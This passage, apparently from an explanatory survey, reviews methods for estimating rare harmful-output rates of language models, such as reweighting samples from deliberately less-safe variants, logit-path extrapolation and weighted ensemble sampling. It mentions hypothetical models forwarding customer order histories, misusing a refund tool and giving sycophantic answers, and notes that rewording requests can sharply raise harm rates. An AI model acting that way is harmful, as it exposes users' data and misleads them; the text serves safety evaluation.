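where χ² measures how differently the two models divide their harmful responses among the possible kinds. In the third row of the table χ² is zero, and in the last row it is about 16,000. With 400 responses, the developer using the altered version in the last row would have a 99.7% chance of seeing no forwarded order histories. The estimate would then be about 2 per million, five times too low, and its apparent standard error would be small. As with a log, the observed weights can't reveal what the sample missed, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

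### Tests on harmful requests

Research on rare outputs of language models began with the simpler problem of single tokens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, estimates the probability that a model's most likely next token is a particular token when the input is drawn at random. When that probability is very small, ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work on single tokens and proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates of very small probabilities.

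*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, ICML) estimates the probability that a whole response is harmful. It uses 313 requests for harmful help from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no special wording to get around a model's safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

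Angell and colleagues create the altered versions by shifting a model's internal activations towards unsafe behaviour. To keep the importance weights steady, they can blend in the original model's token probabilities or switch to the original model partway through a response. After the switch, every token has a probability ratio of 1, so the response's importance weight stops changing. They choose the settings with an automated search on a tenth of the requests, then use the same altered version for all of them.

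The reweighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses to match those from ordinary sampling. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues checked the method on five models by comparing estimates from 1,000 reweighted responses to each request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and most agreed closely.

This check is weak for the rarest harms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the ordinary sample contains one harmful response on average. If it contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2.5 to 560 per million. The comparison also left out requests whose ordinary sample contained no harmful responses. A request with a true rate of 2 in 100,000 would have had only an 18% chance of being included, and if included, its reference value would have been at least five times too high. The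 comparison therefore can't verify the paper's smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹².

Angell and colleagues also estimated rates of sycophancy and hallucination in two models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. Reweighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

### Extrapolating along a path between models

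In May 2026 Pernice and Aranguri proposed logit-path extrapolation, another way to use a less safe variant. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method generates text from a weighted average of the candidate's logits and the variant's. When the variant has most of the weight, harm occurs often enough for the developer to count cases. As the candidate's weight increases, the logarithm of the harm rate falls in a roughly straight line, which the developer extends to the candidate. If the rate fell from 20% to 2% to 0.2% in equal steps and the candidate were three steps further along, the estimate would be 2 per million.

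Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, using harmful requests it had refused in all 100 attempts. They tried to predict which of these requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. That figure measures how well the method sorts requests into two groups, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimated rates are. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but for that comparison they drew responses directly from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

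Pernice and Aranguri observed a straight line in their experiments, but no theory guarantees one, and they say it may not hold elsewhere. One reader objected that the variant may misbehave differently from the candidate. If the variant in the courier example only quotes addresses, the line gives an estimate of 2 per million, which misses the forwarded order histories. Training a variant to fail more often could make this problem worse, because it might learn to favour one kind of failure so strongly that the candidate's own tendencies hardly affect the blend.

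The reader suggested capping how much more likely each token can be under the blend than under the candidate, much as Prinster and colleagues cap actions. This would also give the developer a lower limit on the candidate's harm rate, but not an upper limit. For example, if the caps multiply to 1,000 over a whole response and the blend does harm in 20% of responses, the candidate must do harm in at least 2 in 10,000.

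#### Two checkpoints and one batch

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply extrapolation to checkpoints from before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made to the logits, and continue past the earlier checkpoint until the failure is common. They then need to label only one batch of responses, because the slope of the line can be calculated from the failures in that batch:

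$$\frac{d\log P(\alpha)}{d\alpha}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial\log p_\alpha(a\mid x)}{\partial\alpha}\;\middle|\;a\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

Here α is the position along the path, P is the failure rate, and p_α is the probability of a response at that position. The right-hand side averages how quickly the log-probability of each sampled failure changes along the path.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens. A response counted as a failure if the comparison's running time could reveal information about the tokens. A batch of 1,024 responses at one point on the path contained 124 failures, which gave the rate and the slope. For 37 of 41 targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct measurement. The method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled responses. It also needed an unlabelled scan to choose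 where on the path to sample.

Extrapolating so far makes the estimate sensitive to errors in the slope. The trained checkpoint was 5.5 units along the path from that batch. If the logarithm of the rate fell by 1.5 per unit, a 10% error in the slope would change the estimate by a factor of 2.3.

Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same responses. Reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions that fail in only one way, but it sometimes made large errors for whole functions that can fail in several ways. Extrapolation avoided those errors. A developer can calculate both estimates from one batch and treat a disagreement as a warning, though both could still miss the same kind of failure.

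### Much rarer events

Yang and colleagues tested estimates of even smaller probabilities on events whose true probabilities they could calculate precisely, such as a given word appearing in a short passage. They trained a separate altered version of the model for each event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, 95% of estimates from 128 responses were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average.

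Training each altered version took another 38,400 responses. Even counting these, the method used over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. But for a sequence of three common words with a probability of 2.6 in 1,000, it used about 60 times more. The method also saved fewer responses when an event could happen in more ways. It reduced the number of responses needed by a factor of up to 2,090 when three words had to appear in a fixed order, but only up to 196 when any order counted. A real harm, such as revealing an address, can take far more forms than three words in any order.

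*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of an altered version. The developer generates many responses, pausing at intervals to create more continuations of the partial responses that seem likely to end in the harm. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look risky. The developer could continue 500 copies drawn from those 10, each with a weight of 0.01/500, and 500 drawn from the other 990, each with a weight of 0.99/500. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is right on average even if the developer's guesses about risk are poor. If the definition of the harm changes, the developer can reuse the same responses, whereas an altered version designed for the old definition may miss the new harm.

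### Contexts, tools and twenty candidates

These methods can estimate the rate of a harm that never appears in the log, as long as the log contains situations in which the candidate might cause it. They help most when the harm is a rare response to ordinary contexts. But if the candidate always does harm in one context out of 100,000 and never in any other, a sample of 1,000 logged contexts has only a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and using a less safe version of the candidate doesn't raise that chance.

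Small changes in context can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The shop's log may be missing some of the most dangerous wordings.

Searching for rare inputs is a separate problem. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from a known probability distribution and move step by step towards those that provoke extreme behaviour, such as very long responses. They estimated the probabilities of some of these behaviours with as few as 200 evaluations, but say the results don't indicate how often the behaviours would occur in deployment.

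The less safe version also has to be capable of the same harms as the candidate. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that blending two models' logits can only produce behaviour that those models already support. If a candidate has learned a new way to misuse the refund tool, a less safe version made from an older checkpoint may never misuse it that way.

A grader's mistakes can also make the estimate far too high. In the courier example, if the altered version does harm 20% of the time, its harmless responses each have a weight of 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them, the estimate rises by about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the true rate. Correctly flagged responses have a weight of 0.00005, so the developer can find most of these false alarms by reading the few flagged responses with large weights.

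The method remains largely untested on tasks with many steps. Angell and colleagues studied single responses from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They suggest using a simulated user to extend the method to whole conversations, but the weights from every turn would then have to be multiplied together. Evaluating an agent that uses tools would also require simulating those tools.

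The developer also has to repeat most of this work for each candidate. With 1,000 logged contexts and 500 responses to each, twenty candidates would require 10 million responses, plus those used to choose the altered versions. Some candidates can share a batch of labelled responses, as when Reichherzer and colleagues use one batch to estimate failure rates for the checkpoints before and after safety training. For less closely related candidates, the developer could reweight one batch to each of them, but an estimate would be reliable only if the batch contained that candidate's kinds of harm in roughly the right proportions.
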